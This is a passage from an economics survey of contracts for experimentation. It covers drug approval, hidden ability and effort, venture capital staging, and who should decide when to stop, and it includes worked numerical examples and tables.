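The principal may also face an agent who stops too early. *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan 2022) models a drug company that runs trials and a regulator who decides whether to approve the drug. Both see the results. The company pays more for the trials than the regulator does and can quit at any time. It would accept weaker evidence for approval than the regulator would, and it would prefer less testing. Guo's principal, by contrast, controls the experimentation throughout and never has to persuade the agent to stay.

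If the regulator made every decision herself, she would approve the drug when the evidence reached a fixed standard and reject it when the evidence fell to a fixed lower level. When the company can walk away, a fixed standard is no longer best. Suppose she would break even by approving the drug at a belief of 0.6 that it works. She requires 0.9, and the company would give up if the belief fell to 0.2. If she lowers the standard to 0.8 at that point, the company has a reason to continue. If it then continues until the belief reaches either 0.8 or 0.1, the drug has a one in seven chance of approval, and she would gain from approving it because 0.8 is above her break-even belief. If she kept the standard at 0.9, the company would quit and she would get nothing.

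McClellan proves that the best rule makes this adjustment gradually. The standard stays fixed until the evidence becomes so poor that the company would otherwise quit. After that, each time the evidence reaches a new low, the regulator lowers the standard just enough to keep the company going, and she never raises it again. If the evidence falls to a lower limit, she lets the company stop.

A bad run of results therefore makes approval easier, whereas under Guo's sliding deadline a long period without success brings the end closer. The difference comes from the direction of the bias, since Guo's principal has to restrain the agent, while the regulator has to keep the company from leaving. The regulator's concessions lead to more mistaken approvals after long trials. One in ten drugs approved at a belief of 0.9 doesn't work, compared with one in five at 0.8.

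McClellan shows that the same outcome can occur in equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour from which neither side gains by departing, even if the regulator cannot bind herself. This holds even though she would have reason to raise the standard again when the evidence recovers.

If the company knows more about the drug than the regulator does at the start, the best rule may include a fast track. A company that reports a promising drug gets a lower approval standard at first. If the evidence then falls to a set level, the company loses the fast track and faces a higher standard than before. This deters a company with a less promising drug from claiming otherwise, because it expects a greater chance of bad results that would trigger the higher standard.

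## Paying an agent whose effort is hidden

Guo's agent wants to run the project for longer than the principal does. The agent in Halac and colleagues' model works only for pay, so the principal can end the project by ending the payments. But she cannot see his effort or his ability, so she usually stops some agents too early.

In each period the agent either works, at a cost c to himself, or idles. If he works and the project is good, he succeeds in that period with probability λ; otherwise he can't succeed. Everyone sees a success, which is worth 1 to the principal and ends the project. The probability λ measures the agent's ability, which is either high or low, and only he knows which. Both parties start with the same belief about whether the project is good, and for now the principal can make the agent pay her.

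### Why a better agent may stop sooner

The efficient rule is to work as long as the current belief times λ, which is the chance of success in the next period, is at least c. Unlike in the exponential bandit, a success here ends the project, so there are no later gains to justify working at a loss, and patience doesn't affect the rule.

Suppose the prior belief is 0.5 and c is 0.1. The table gives the chance of success in each period for three agents who have worked in every period so far without succeeding.

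| Ability λ | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Efficient number of periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.107 | 0.090 | 0.074 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.100 | 0.056 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.450 | 0.082 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 1 |

The middle agent exactly breaks even in period 3, which the rule counts as worth working.

A more able agent is more likely to succeed at any given belief, which is a reason to let him continue, but his failures are also stronger evidence against the project. When the agent with λ = 0.9 fails once, the belief falls from 0.5 to 0.09, and a second attempt isn't worth its cost. The agent with λ = 0.25 learns so little from a failure that he should try again. The agent with λ = 0.9 still has the highest overall chance of success, at 45 per cent, compared with 44 and 22 per cent for the others.

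A short run may therefore mean that the agent is very good or rather poor. A principal who doesn't know the agent's ability can't work out the efficient stopping time from the results alone.

### One secret costs the principal nothing

If the principal knows the agent's ability but can't see his effort, she can sell him the project. She promises him the full value of a success, which is 1, and takes the whole expected profit as an entry fee. In the example, the fee is 0.031 for the agent with λ = 0.25 and 0.2 for the one with λ = 0.5. The agent works for the efficient time because he then bears all the costs and collects all the gains.

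If the principal can see the agent's effort but doesn't know his ability, she can pay him 0.1 for each period he works. She offers one contract for up to two periods and another for up to three. Under either contract, his pay just covers his effort, so he has no reason to lie about his ability.

### Where the information rent comes from

Neither method works when ability and effort are both hidden. In an example without discounting, the agent has either λ = 0.25 or λ = 0.5. The principal would like the less able agent to work for two periods and the more able one for three.

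In period 2, the less able agent has a 0.107 chance of success, so he needs a bonus of at least 0.1/0.107 = 0.933 to work. The principal must offer the same bonus in period 1. If she offered only 0.8, which would cover his effort in that period alone, he would do better to idle in period 1 and work in period 2. His belief would still be 0.5, because he had tested nothing, and his expected profit would be 0.017. With a bonus of 0.933 in both periods he also makes 0.017, which she takes back through the entry fee.

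An abler agent who claims to be less able pays the same fee for the same bonus as a less able agent, but he succeeds 37.5 per cent of the time instead of 22 per cent, which earns him 0.158. To persuade him to choose the contract meant for him, the principal must let him earn at least 0.158 from it. This information rent takes up most of the 0.2 profit that his work creates.

The principal can reduce the abler agent's rent by shortening the less able agent's contract. If that contract lasts one period, a bonus of 0.8 is enough and the abler agent's rent falls to 0.1. This saves her 0.058 on each abler agent and loses her 0.006 on each less able one, whose second period was barely worth its cost. If 15 per cent of agents are the abler type, the saving outweighs the loss, and her best menu is as follows.

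| | Less able agent | Abler agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fee he pays at the start | none | 0.1 |
| Bonus for a success | 0.8 | 1 |
| Longest run | 1 period | 3 periods |
| His expected gain | none | 0.1 |

The less able agent won't take the other contract because he would lose 0.069 by taking it. If fewer than about 10 per cent of agents are able, the principal gives the less able agent his full two periods. If more than 20 per cent are able, she doesn't hire the less able agent.

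Halac and colleagues prove the general result that the abler agent always works for the efficient length of time, while the less able agent never works longer than is efficient and usually stops too early. Extending the less able agent's work past the efficient time would never help the principal, because the extra period would lose money and raise the abler agent's rent.

Raising the share of able agents can lower the average success rate. When that share rises from 9 to 11 per cent in the example, the principal cuts the less able agent's run from two periods to one, and the average success rate falls from 24 to 16 per cent. A funder who compared two fields by their success rates could easily be wrong about which had the better researchers.

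The uncertainty about the project is also essential. If the principal and the agent both knew that the project was good, the less able agent's later periods would be worth as much as his earlier ones, so the principal would either exclude him altogether or have no reason to shorten his run.

The proofs are harder when the abler agent should stop sooner than the less able one, as with λ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, because an abler agent who took the less able agent's contract might work for only part of it. For this case, Halac and colleagues work out the best payments only without discounting, although the result about stopping times holds generally.

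### Why a later success earns a larger bonus

Without discounting, the less able agent's bonus is the same in every period. With discounting, it rises. If δ is the value now of a payment of 1 made one period later, p is the belief in each period and T is the last period, the bonuses are

b(T) = c / (p(T)λ)

b(t) = (1 − δ) c / (p(t)λ) + δ b(t + 1) for earlier periods

The term c/(pλ) is the bonus that would just cover the agent's cost of effort if there were no later periods, and it rises as the belief falls. The rest of the formula is the extra pay needed to keep the agent from waiting. The more he values the later bonuses, the more the principal must pay him to work now. An impatient agent values them less, so she can offer him less at the start.

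The principal can get the same effort with penalties. She pays the agent in advance and takes some money back after each period without a success. Each penalty equals (1 − δ)c/(pλ) until the last period, when it jumps to c/(pλ), where p is the current belief that the project is good if the agent has worked in every period so far. If the prior is 0.85, λ is 0.1, c is 0.06, δ is 0.5 and the contract lasts ten periods, the penalty rises from about 0.35 in the first period to 0.42 in the ninth, then jumps to 0.87 in the tenth.

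| Period | Bonus for succeeding in this period | Or: penalty for not having succeeded yet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The jump occurs because a success in period 9 saves the agent two penalties, the one due then and the one due in period 10. A success in period 10 saves him only one, so that penalty alone has to be large enough to make him work.

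Both kinds of contract exist in practice. Halac and colleagues compare the penalties to book contracts, in which an author may have to repay his advance if he doesn't deliver on time. They compare the bonuses to contract farming, in which a company sells seeds to a farmer and promises to buy the crop at prices set in advance. Under the penalty contract, the agent would quit in any period if he could, because he expects only further losses, while under the bonus contract he always has something to gain by staying.

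The rising bonuses don't encourage an agent to hide an early success and report it later, because they rise more slowly than delayed payments lose value. In the table, an agent who succeeds in period 9 gets 0.86 if he reports it at once. If he waits, he gets 0.87, which is worth only 0.44 to him in period 9. Halac, Kartik and Liu prove this for all their contracts in their *Supplementary Appendix for “Optimal Contracts for Experimentation”*.

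There is little direct evidence on these payment schedules. Halac and colleagues discuss a field experiment in Zambia, where farmers bought a new kind of tree and received a reward if the trees were still alive after a year. Of the farmers who paid a positive price, 35 per cent had no trees left by then. Halac and colleagues predict that a series of rewards, rising over time, would keep more farmers going, but the experiment didn't test this.

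### When the agent cannot pay

The entry fee and the penalties both take money from the agent. Under limited liability the principal can't do that, so she stops the abler agent too early as well. Suppose she knew the agent's λ was 0.5. To make him work for one period she would have to offer a bonus of 0.4, for two periods 0.6, and for three periods 1, the full value of a success to her. Her expected profit would be 0.15 from one or two periods and zero from the efficient three. With the fee, she would make 0.2 by letting him work for all three.

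The supplement covers the case where effort and ability are both hidden, there is no discounting, and the abler agent should work longer. The less able agent never works longer than the abler one, and neither works longer than is efficient. To get work out of an agent after the efficient time, the principal would have to pay a bonus of more than 1 for a success worth 1, and she has no fee to make up the loss.

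The less able agent may now get a rent too. In the two-period contract, he keeps the 0.017 that the fee used to take back. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2017), in *Clarifications for “Optimal Contracts for Experimentation”*, corrected their original statement on this point. He gets a rent only if his contract lasts more than one period, because the rent comes from his option to idle now and work later. In a one-period contract he can't put off the work, and a bonus of 0.8 only covers his effort. The clarification adds that the main results assume the principal hires the less able agent. If she doesn't, the abler agent has no other contract he could take instead, so without limited liability he gets no rent.

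Limited liability can also take milder forms. For example, an author may have to repay his advance, but never more than that. Halac and colleagues expect similar conclusions in such cases, but they don't prove them.

All of this concerns a single agent, but in practice several agents may work on related projects and learn from one another's results. Moroni's 2022 model covers several agents whose effort is hidden, but not agents with hidden differences in ability.

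### When the principal still uses the result after failure

In Halac and colleagues' model, nobody produces anything if the project ends without a success. Khalil, Lawarree and Rodivilov (2020) change this assumption in *Learning from Failures* and find that the principal may want the agent to experiment for longer than is efficient.

Their agent first runs experiments to find out whether a product will be expensive to make, then makes it regardless of the results. If an experiment shows that the cost is high, as an early drug trial might reveal side effects, both parties learn it. If he finds nothing, both become more confident that the cost is low, but an abler agent becomes confident faster. The principal can see the experiments, so effort isn't hidden, but she doesn't know the agent's ability. She must also pay him at least what she expects production to cost.

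Suppose the cost per unit is 5 with prior probability 0.7 and 0.5 otherwise. If the cost is 5, an able agent finds out with probability 0.35 in each experiment and a less able one with probability 0.2. After five experiments that find nothing, the able agent expects a cost of 1.46 and the less able one expects 2.45. An able agent who has claimed to be less able receives 2.45 for each unit and keeps the difference between that and its own expected cost.

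This difference grows at first but later shrinks, because both agents eventually become almost certain that the cost is low. After ten experiments it is 0.76. The able agent is also less likely to reach production without finding the truth, which is the only case where he can profit from his lie. Allowing for both effects, his expected rent per unit is 0.16 if the contract allows one experiment, 0.38 if it allows five and 0.24 if it allows ten. Extending the contract from five experiments to ten therefore cuts his rent by more than a third.

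Longer experimentation lowers the rent here because the parties still have a decision to make after failure. Knowing more than the principal at the end is worth money to the agent only if production follows, and more experiments reduce this advantage. Khalil and colleagues note that the amount produced after failure can be fixed in advance, as long as it is positive. The principal may then choose to experiment for longer than is efficient, for example when the cost is very likely to be high and the two kinds of agent are both good, and almost equally good, at finding this out.

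The best contract may also pay for failure. Sometimes the able agent and the less able agent are each tempted to claim to be the other. The principal then rewards each for the event that most sets him apart. The able agent gets a bonus for succeeding in the first experiment, where he is 1.75 times as likely to succeed as the other. The less able agent gets his reward at the end. In the example, if he has five experiments or fewer, she should pay him for finding nothing, since the able agent is less likely to find nothing. If he has six or more, she should pay him for a success in the last experiment, because an able agent would probably have succeeded earlier. The run is shorter when experiments are expensive, so Khalil and colleagues expect firms to tolerate failure more in oil drilling than in online advertising.

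Khalil, Lawarrée and Rodivilov (2024), in *Rewarding success and failure*, show that the principal can still choose to reward failure when effort is hidden, even though such a reward seems to invite idleness. As in Guo's model, the agents differ in how optimistic they are about the project, not in ability. If experiments are cheap and accurate, the principal rewards the less optimistic agent for failing and lets him continue past the efficient time. She also has to raise his rewards for success so that he doesn't idle on purpose. If experiments are expensive and inaccurate, hidden effort is the larger problem, so she pays only for success, and both kinds of agent stop too early.

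### Evidence on tolerating early failure

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) gives another reason to pay for failure. The agent can use a familiar method or try a new one over two periods. If he is paid for good results from the start, he stays with the familiar method, since a new one will probably fail at first. Manso finds that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for later success. The principal's worry is the opposite of the one in Guo's model, because Manso's agent may give up on an uncertain method too soon or never try it.

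*Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment on how pay affects exploration. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for twenty periods. They could keep to a strategy that they knew worked or look for a better one, for example by moving the stand. One group received a fixed wage, another received half the profits from all twenty periods, and a third received half the profits from only the last ten, so poor results in the first ten did not reduce their pay. The third group explored more and was more likely to find the best strategy than either of the other groups. The threat of dismissal for poor early results reduced exploration, and a promised payment on dismissal partly restored it.

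The experiment shows that the timing of rewards can matter even when people spend very little of their own effort or time. But the participants knew that the game would end after twenty periods and that a better strategy existed, so the results are of little help in deciding how long to tolerate failure on a project that may be hopeless.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American charity, with similarly accomplished scientists who held grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The institute gives its scientists long appointments and tolerates early failure, while the government grants have shorter review cycles and are harder to renew after poor results. The institute's scientists published 39 per cent more papers than one would otherwise have expected, and 96 per cent more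 papers among the most cited 1 per cent. They also moved into new topics more often.

The institute chooses its scientists, so the comparison isn't randomised. Azoulay and colleagues compared each scientist's record before and after the appointment, and gave more weight to the government-funded scientists who most resembled the institute's. Even if this removes the effect of selection, the study can't separate the effect of tolerance for failure from the effect of the greater freedom the institute gives its scientists over what to study.

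### An agent who pays only to enter

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) treats payment as a statistical problem. The agent pays a fee once, at the start, and then generates data for as long as he likes at no further cost. The principal pays him according to the evidence and wants to ensure that an agent with nothing to offer, such as a company with a useless drug, can't expect to profit, however he decides when to stop.

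The agent may stop the trial at a lucky moment. Even a useless drug will look good at some point if the trial goes on for long enough, so he could easily exploit a reward for ordinary statistical significance. Chugg and colleagues use a measure of evidence called an e-process. Its expected value is at most 1 for an agent with nothing to offer, whatever his stopping rule.

For example, suppose a useless drug cures half of the patients. The evidence starts at 1, and the principal multiplies it by 1.5 for each patient who recovers and by 0.5 for each one who doesn't. With a useless drug, the average multiplier is 1, so the evidence doesn't grow on average. If the principal pays the entry fee times the evidence at the end, the company gets back, on average, no more than its fee. With a drug that cures 70 per cent, the average multiplier is 1.2, and after ten patients the company can expect about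 six times its fee. Chugg and colleagues prove that when the reward comes at the end, every contract that deters useless drugs must have this form, with payments equal to the fee times an e-process.

The principal may prefer to pay in stages, for instance by letting the company sell the drug to more patients as the evidence improves. She can't take these rewards back if the evidence later gets worse, so she has to be less generous. A useless drug has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching evidence of 10, and at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. If the fee is 100, she could therefore pay 500 when the evidence first reaches 10 and another 5,000 when it reaches 100. A company with a useless drug would then expect at most 50 from each payment, so no more than the fee in total.

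This requires the principal to know much less than the contracts of Halac and colleagues do. The principal needs to know what the data from a useless drug would look like, but not how common useless drugs are or how much the agent values money. The entry fee serves one purpose of the fee in their model, which is to keep out agents who don't expect to do well. But the agent in this model can't idle, because each round produces real data.

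The guarantee limits what the principal pays out but doesn't determine when the project should end. In the drug example, each extra patient raises the expected reward of a company with a good drug by a fifth and costs it nothing, so a company that cared only about its expected reward would never stop. Chugg and colleagues therefore let the principal commit in advance to a stopping rule of her own, such as a budget or a review date. The guarantee against useless drugs holds under any such rule. An earlier version by Bates and colleagues can charge the agent for each round, but the number of rounds has to be fixed before the trial begins.

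## Funding in instalments and the wish to keep the money coming

An entrepreneur who can spend his investor's money on himself has a reason to keep a project going even after he has stopped believing in it, because each new round gives him more money he could take. Bergemann and Hege (1997) work out what it costs an investor to make the entrepreneur spend the money on the project in *Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard and Learning*.

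The entrepreneur has no money of his own, so the funder gives him 1 in each round. If he spends it on the project and the project is good, it succeeds in that round with probability λ. If he keeps it, he gains 1 and the project cannot succeed in that round. Success ends the project and yields a prize that the two share. The entrepreneur gets nothing after a failure, because paying him then would also reward him for keeping the money. The funder can therefore influence him only through his share of the prize, which can vary from round to round.

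### What it costs to keep him honest

Suppose there are two rounds, λ is 0.2, the prior belief is 0.5 and nobody discounts the future. If the entrepreneur spends the first round's money on the project and it fails, the belief falls to 0.444, so a second attempt has a 0.089 chance of success. Diverting the last round's money gives him 1 for certain, so he will spend it on the project only if his share of the prize is at least 1/0.089, or 11.25.

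Let x be his share in the first round. If he spends the money on the project, he has a 0.1 chance of receiving x and a 0.9 chance of reaching the last round, which is worth 1 to him. His expected payoff is 0.1x + 0.9.

If he diverts the money, he gets 1 now and is sure to reach the last round. The funder doesn't know he diverted it and lowers her belief to 0.444, so she still offers 11.25 for a success. His own belief is still 0.5, and the last round is worth 0.1 × 11.25 = 1.125 to him. Diverting brings him 2.125 in all, so x must be at least 12.25.

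If the funder sees the diversion, her belief also stays at 0.5, and she needs to offer only 10 in the last round. That round is then worth 1 to him, diverting brings 2, and a first-round share of 11 is enough. The share of 12.25 has three parts:

| What the first-round share pays for | Amount |
|---|---|
| The money he could take in this round | 10 |
| The next round's money, which he loses if the project succeeds | 1 |
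| The private optimism he would gain by diverting | 1.25 |

Bergemann and Hege call the last part a learning rent. It is an information rent, like the one the abler agent earns in Halac and colleagues' model, but here the entrepreneur creates his private information himself by diverting the money.

The middle part comes from the entrepreneur's wish to keep the money coming. An agent in Halac and colleagues' model who faced the same odds, with effort costing him 1 a round, would need a bonus of 11.25 in each round. That agent only breaks even in the last round, so he loses nothing if an early success cancels it. The diverting entrepreneur would lose 1, so his first-round share has to be 1 higher.

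The cost rises quickly with the number of rounds. The agent's first-round share must be 14.8 with three rounds ahead and 21.2 with five. With more rounds, he has more future money to lose by succeeding and more time to profit from knowing that the project has not been tested.

The example leaves out discounting, which would make it cheaper to keep him honest. If he values a payment in the next round at 90 per cent of the same payment now, the 12.25 falls to about 12.0. The example also leaves out the funder's own return. To recover the 1 she pays in each round, she needs a share of 10 in the first round and 11.25 in the last.

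The most important simplification is that the number of rounds is fixed at two, whatever happens. If the funder sees the entrepreneur divert the first payment, the project is as promising as it was at the start, so if two rounds were worth funding then, they still are. An entrepreneur who expects her to reason this way can divert the money, ask for two more rounds and do the same again. The figure of 11 holds only if the funder would refuse that request.

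### Why funding ends too early

Suppose a success is worth 25, and each round costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.2 if the project is good. A round is then worth running as long as the probability that the project is good is at least 0.2. If that probability starts at 0.5, it falls below 0.2 after seven rounds without a success.

The funder stops much sooner, after two rounds. Even in a last round, the expected prize has to cover both the 1 she puts in and the 1 the entrepreneur could have taken, so the belief that the project is good must be at least 0.4, twice the efficient cutoff. A good project has a 36 per cent chance of succeeding in two rounds, compared with 79 per cent in seven.

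A long-term contract can keep the project funded for longer. The funder takes a larger share of the prize in the early rounds, when the project is promising, and in return she keeps paying in later rounds that lose her money. With a prize of 50, for example, she would stop after seven rounds if each round had to pay for itself. A long-term contract can cover eight full rounds, while the efficient number is ten. The contract can't go further because every added round raises the share that the entrepreneur needs in all the earlier ones.

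The funder expects to lose about 0.27 on the eighth round and would like to withdraw before it, so the contract works only if she can't. Bergemann and Hege (1997) assume that the parties never renegotiate, that is, never replace their agreement with one that suits both better. They drop this assumption in later work.

### When the funder cannot bind herself

*The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2005) models an investor who makes a new funding decision each period. In relationship financing, she sees whether the entrepreneur spends the money on the project, but could not prove in court that he diverted it. In arm's-length financing, she doesn't see how he spends it. Funding stops too early in both cases. The pace of funding slows over time in relationship financing and speeds up in arm's-length financing.

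Watching the agent is not enough, even when both parties know the project is good. Suppose that full funding costs 1 a month, λ is 0.2 a month, the discount rate is 5 per cent a month and a success is worth 25. If the funder always funded him in full, he could take 1 a month for ever, which is worth 20 today. He would need 20 from a success to replace that stream, plus 5 to give up the money he could take now. The funder needs another 5 to recover her costs, so together they need 30, which is more than the 25 a success is worth.

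She therefore releases the money more slowly. At three quarters of full speed the stream is worth only 15, and 15 + 5 + 5 is exactly 25. The project takes a third longer on average than it should, although nobody doubts that it will succeed.

She could instead fund him in full and threaten to drop permanently to three quarters of full speed if he ever diverts money. An honest entrepreneur's position is worth 16 under full funding and 15 under the slower funding. Diverting money for a moment would gain him almost nothing and lose him 1, so the threat would keep him honest if he believed it.

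In a 2001 working paper, Bergemann and Hege explain why slower funding would not last after the agent diverts money. The diversion leaves the project unchanged. Returning to full speed would make the agent better off by 1 and cost the investor nothing, since she only recovers her outlay at either speed. He would propose it, and she would have no reason to refuse. Bergemann and Hege therefore rule out any arrangement in which the parties' belief is unchanged but they are stuck with worse terms than those they had already found acceptable.

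If the project may be bad, the belief falls as the money runs through it, and a smaller expected prize has to cover the same claims. For the same figures, the equations in the working paper give these speeds:

| Current belief that the project is good | Speed if she sees how he uses the money | Speed if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 49% | 78% |
| 0.6 | 9% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 100% |
| Below 0.4 | No funding | No funding |

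When the investor sees everything, funding becomes very slow as the belief approaches 0.4. The entrepreneur can always divert the money and come back with the project unchanged, so the only way to make diversion less attractive is to pay more slowly.

When the funder can't see how the agent spends the money, each round she pays for makes her less confident in the project, whether or not he tested it. After enough rounds she stops funding him, and she has no evidence that would change her mind, so she is committed to a final date. Near that date he has little future funding to lose, so she can fund him in full. At the start of a promising project he has many rounds ahead of him, so she may have to fund him slowly at first.

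The drawback is that an entrepreneur the funder can't observe also earns the learning rent. The 2005 article describes the choice as a trade-off between weak commitment in relationship financing and information rent in arm's-length financing. The 2001 version went further and concluded that funding is faster at every belief if the funder doesn't observe the entrepreneur, as in the table. But that result assumes the project has no outside time limit. The working paper notes that a short enough fixed limit would reverse it, and in the two-round example observation did reduce what the funder had to pay to keep the entrepreneur honest.

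The working paper also finds that the loosening pattern holds only when the prize is more than four times what a good project spends on average before it succeeds. Here that average is 5, so the prize must exceed 20. For projects with smaller prizes, funding tightens over time in both situations.

### Making the future worth less

The funder's difficulty also appears in the two-round example with unobserved spending. Suppose again that a success is worth 25 and the funder sets the terms. If she could promise to stop after one round, she would give the entrepreneur 10 of the 25 and expect a profit of 0.1 × 15 − 1 = 0.5.

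If the first round fails, the investor will fund a second, because that round by itself has an expected profit of 0.22. The entrepreneur foresees this and won't spend the first payment on the project unless he gets at least 12.25 if the first round succeeds. Her expected profit over both rounds is then 0.475. She would do better if she could commit to stopping after the first round, but she can't make him believe that she will stop. The difference is larger with a prize of 23, when she would expect 0.30 from a single round and 0.115 from two.

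The more the agent can expect to collect after a failure, the more expensive it is to motivate him now. Hörner and Samuelson (2013), in *Incentives for experimenting agents*, call this a dynamic agency cost. The principal therefore gains if the project is worth less to the agent after a failure, even though this wastes some of its value.

She can do this without cancelling the second round, by halving its size or delaying it until it is worth half as much today. Either change lowers the first-round share from 12.25 to 11.1. It also costs her half the profit from the second round, so it is worthwhile when that round is barely worth funding. In the 2009 draft of *Incentives for experimenting agents*, the best outcomes either weaken the relationship or end it inefficiently early.

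The principal can't just announce such a plan and be believed, so the parties' expectations have to sustain it. Hörner and Samuelson find that in the efficient equilibria, the parties experiment as much as possible during an initial period and then switch to the worst equilibrium available to them. Because the bad outcome is itself an equilibrium, nobody has to keep a promise against their own interest. Expecting the switch, the agent has less to gain by waiting, so it costs less to motivate him in the early rounds. Hörner and Samuelson point out in a discussion-paper version that his effort is also most valuable in those rounds.

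Such a switch might not survive renegotiation. If both parties would be better off returning to full funding, one of them can propose it, and the objection that ruled out the threat of slower funding applies here too. The plan to switch is more credible when the parties have some reason not to reopen the terms. For example, a foundation that has already given next year's budget to other projects can't easily restore a grant.

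Declining rewards don't by themselves show that a funder fears diversion. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), the principal and the agent both want a breakthrough as soon as possible but disagree about how the agent should pursue it. His share of a breakthrough still falls over time because the principal uses the decline to put him under time pressure, which also requires commitment.

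### Stages, monitoring and what happens to the remains

In the 1997 paper, paying in instalments has no benefit by itself. If the entrepreneur's share of the prize is large enough in every round, he spends the money as agreed even if he receives all of it on the first day. Instalments help when the project has intermediate results that the investor can see, such as a working prototype, because she can make the next stage's money depend on them. An entrepreneur who diverts the first stage's money then doesn't receive the next stage's, so he has fewer rounds in which he can profit by putting off the work.

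Investors can also pay to check how the entrepreneur spends the money. Bergemann and Hege find that investors who can prove a diversion should concentrate these checks at the end. In the two-round example, if investors check the last round, they don't need to pay the entrepreneur for honesty in that round. The check also lowers his first-round share to 10, because he no longer has a last-round payment to wait for. Checking the first round saves slightly more in total, 1.225 against 1.125. But the last round takes place only nine times in ten, so each unit of expected spending on checks saves 1.25 in the last round and 1.225 in the first.

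The entrepreneur's share also depends on who gets what is left if the project fails. Suppose the investor can sell the equipment at the end, and the entrepreneur would receive 2 from the sale. The entrepreneur would then have a reason to reach the end without a success, and his last-round share would have to rise from 11.25 to 13.25. Bergemann and Hege conclude that the investor should keep the proceeds. Convertible preferred stock, which venture capitalists commonly use, can achieve this because it gives them a fixed claim that is paid before the entrepreneur's. They can exchange it for ordinary shares if the company succeeds.

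### How venture capitalists stage their money

The best-known study of staging, Gompers's *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (1995), uses a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies. Gompers expected conflicts between investor and entrepreneur to be worst where a company has few tangible assets and much of its value lies in future growth. Investors did check more often, by spacing funding rounds more closely, in industries with fewer tangible assets, higher market values relative to book values and more spending on research. They also concentrated their money in early-stage and high-technology companies, where outsiders know least.

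One would expect this if investors use short rounds to limit what an entrepreneur can do with their money. But companies of this kind are also the most uncertain, and an investor who trusted the entrepreneur completely would still want to see results before paying for more. The data can't separate the two motives or show whether the investors ended the failing ventures too early, which depends on what the abandoned projects would have achieved.

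Bergemann and Hege note that Gompers also found that funding rounds become longer as a venture ages. This resembles the loosening they predict when spending is unobserved, but a simpler explanation is that a company that reaches its fourth round has usually had good news along the way. In their model, the only good news is the success that ends the project.

Later evidence bears more directly on how well the investor can monitor the company. Tian (2011), in *The causes and consequences of venture capital stage financing*, found that investors farther from a company used more rounds, left less time between them and put in less money each time. Distance makes visits more expensive but doesn't make the technology more uncertain, so uncertainty alone is less likely to explain this pattern. Investors may choose different kinds of companies far from home, however, so the pattern doesn't prove that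 difficulty in monitoring is the cause.

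## Who should hold the decision to stop

An investor who pays in instalments decides each round whether to stop. In Guo's model, the principal lets the agent decide until a limit that she set in advance. A principal can also keep the decision and ask the agent each month whether it is time to stop.

### An agent who wants to act late

*Timing Decisions in Organizations* (Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko, 2016) compares these arrangements. In one example, a multinational company has to decide when to close a plant in a struggling region. The local manager knows the plant's prospects better than head office does, but he would have to relocate if it closed, so he wants to close it later than the company would. Head office can't pay him for his advice, check it, or commit to following it.

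Such a plant can illustrate their simplest calculation. Suppose the best closing date for the company is equally likely to be anywhere between month 12 and month 24. The manager knows this date but prefers to close 1.5 months later. Each side's loss is the square of the number of months between the actual closing date and its preferred date.

The manager's best strategy is to say "not yet" until his own preferred date and then recommend closing. If the company's best date is month 17 and his is month 18.5, he speaks up at month 18.5. Head office can then work out that it should have closed the plant at month 17, but waiting longer would only increase the loss, so it closes the plant at once. Because the plant closes on the date he prefers, the manager has no reason to speak earlier or later.

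Head office also has to be willing to wait for him. Suppose he has said nothing by month 18. The best date is then later than month 16.5 and on average is month 20.25, so waiting makes sense. If he is still silent at month 22.5, the best date lies between months 21 and 24. The average is now month 22.5, so head office closes the plant immediately.

A cap would give the same result. If head office could bind itself to any closing rule, the best one would let the manager choose any date up to month 22.5, by the same reasoning that sets the limit in Guo's model. Grenadier and colleagues prove that this equivalence holds generally in their model when the agent wants to act late. The principal gains nothing from being able to commit, because she cannot go back and act earlier, so she follows the agent's advice anyway.

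In the main model of Grenadier and colleagues, conditions also change unpredictably. An oil company must decide when to drill a well. Everyone sees the oil price, but only the regional manager knows how much oil there is. Suppose drilling costs 1, the well's size is between 0.15 and 1, and the manager wants to wait for a price 25 per cent higher than the company does. With the paper's growth, volatility and discount rates, the company would drill a well of size 0.5 at a price of 3.8, and the manager at 4.8. The company follows the manager's recommendations until the price reaches 9.6 and then drills anyway. If he has not recommended drilling by then, the well must be smaller than 0.25. The average size in that range is 0.2, and 9.6 is the price at which the company would want to drill a well of that size.

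The company sets no final price if the well might be almost empty, because it then always has enough left to learn from the manager. The manager in effect decides when to stop, although the company keeps the right to decide. If his preferences differ too much from the company's, it ignores him. In the plant example, head office closes at month 18 regardless of his advice if he wants to close at least six months late.

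### An agent who wants to act early

Grenadier and colleagues contrast the plant closure with a product launch. The product manager likes running a larger business, so he wants to launch too soon. Suppose the numbers are the same as for the plant, except that he prefers to launch 1.5 months before the company's best date. If that date is month 17, he would like to recommend month 15.5. But head office would infer the best date and wait until month 17. Knowing this, he would speak up even earlier, and head office would discount his advice further. As a result, he can credibly convey only roughly whether the best date is early or late. Talking every month works no better than talking once at the start.

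The table gives head office's average loss, in squared months.

| Arrangement | Manager wants to act late | Manager wants to act early |
|---|---|---|
| Head office decides without asking | 12 | 12 |
| Head office asks once, at the start | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| Head office keeps asking and decides | 1.875 | 5.25 |
| Manager decides | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Best rule, if head office can bind itself | 1.875 | 1.875 |

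When the manager wants to act early, head office does better by handing him the decision than by keeping it and listening to his advice, as long as his bias is less than about three and a half months. It does better still by waiting until month 13.5 to hand the decision over. This is the best possible rule, because head office only needs to prevent very early launches.

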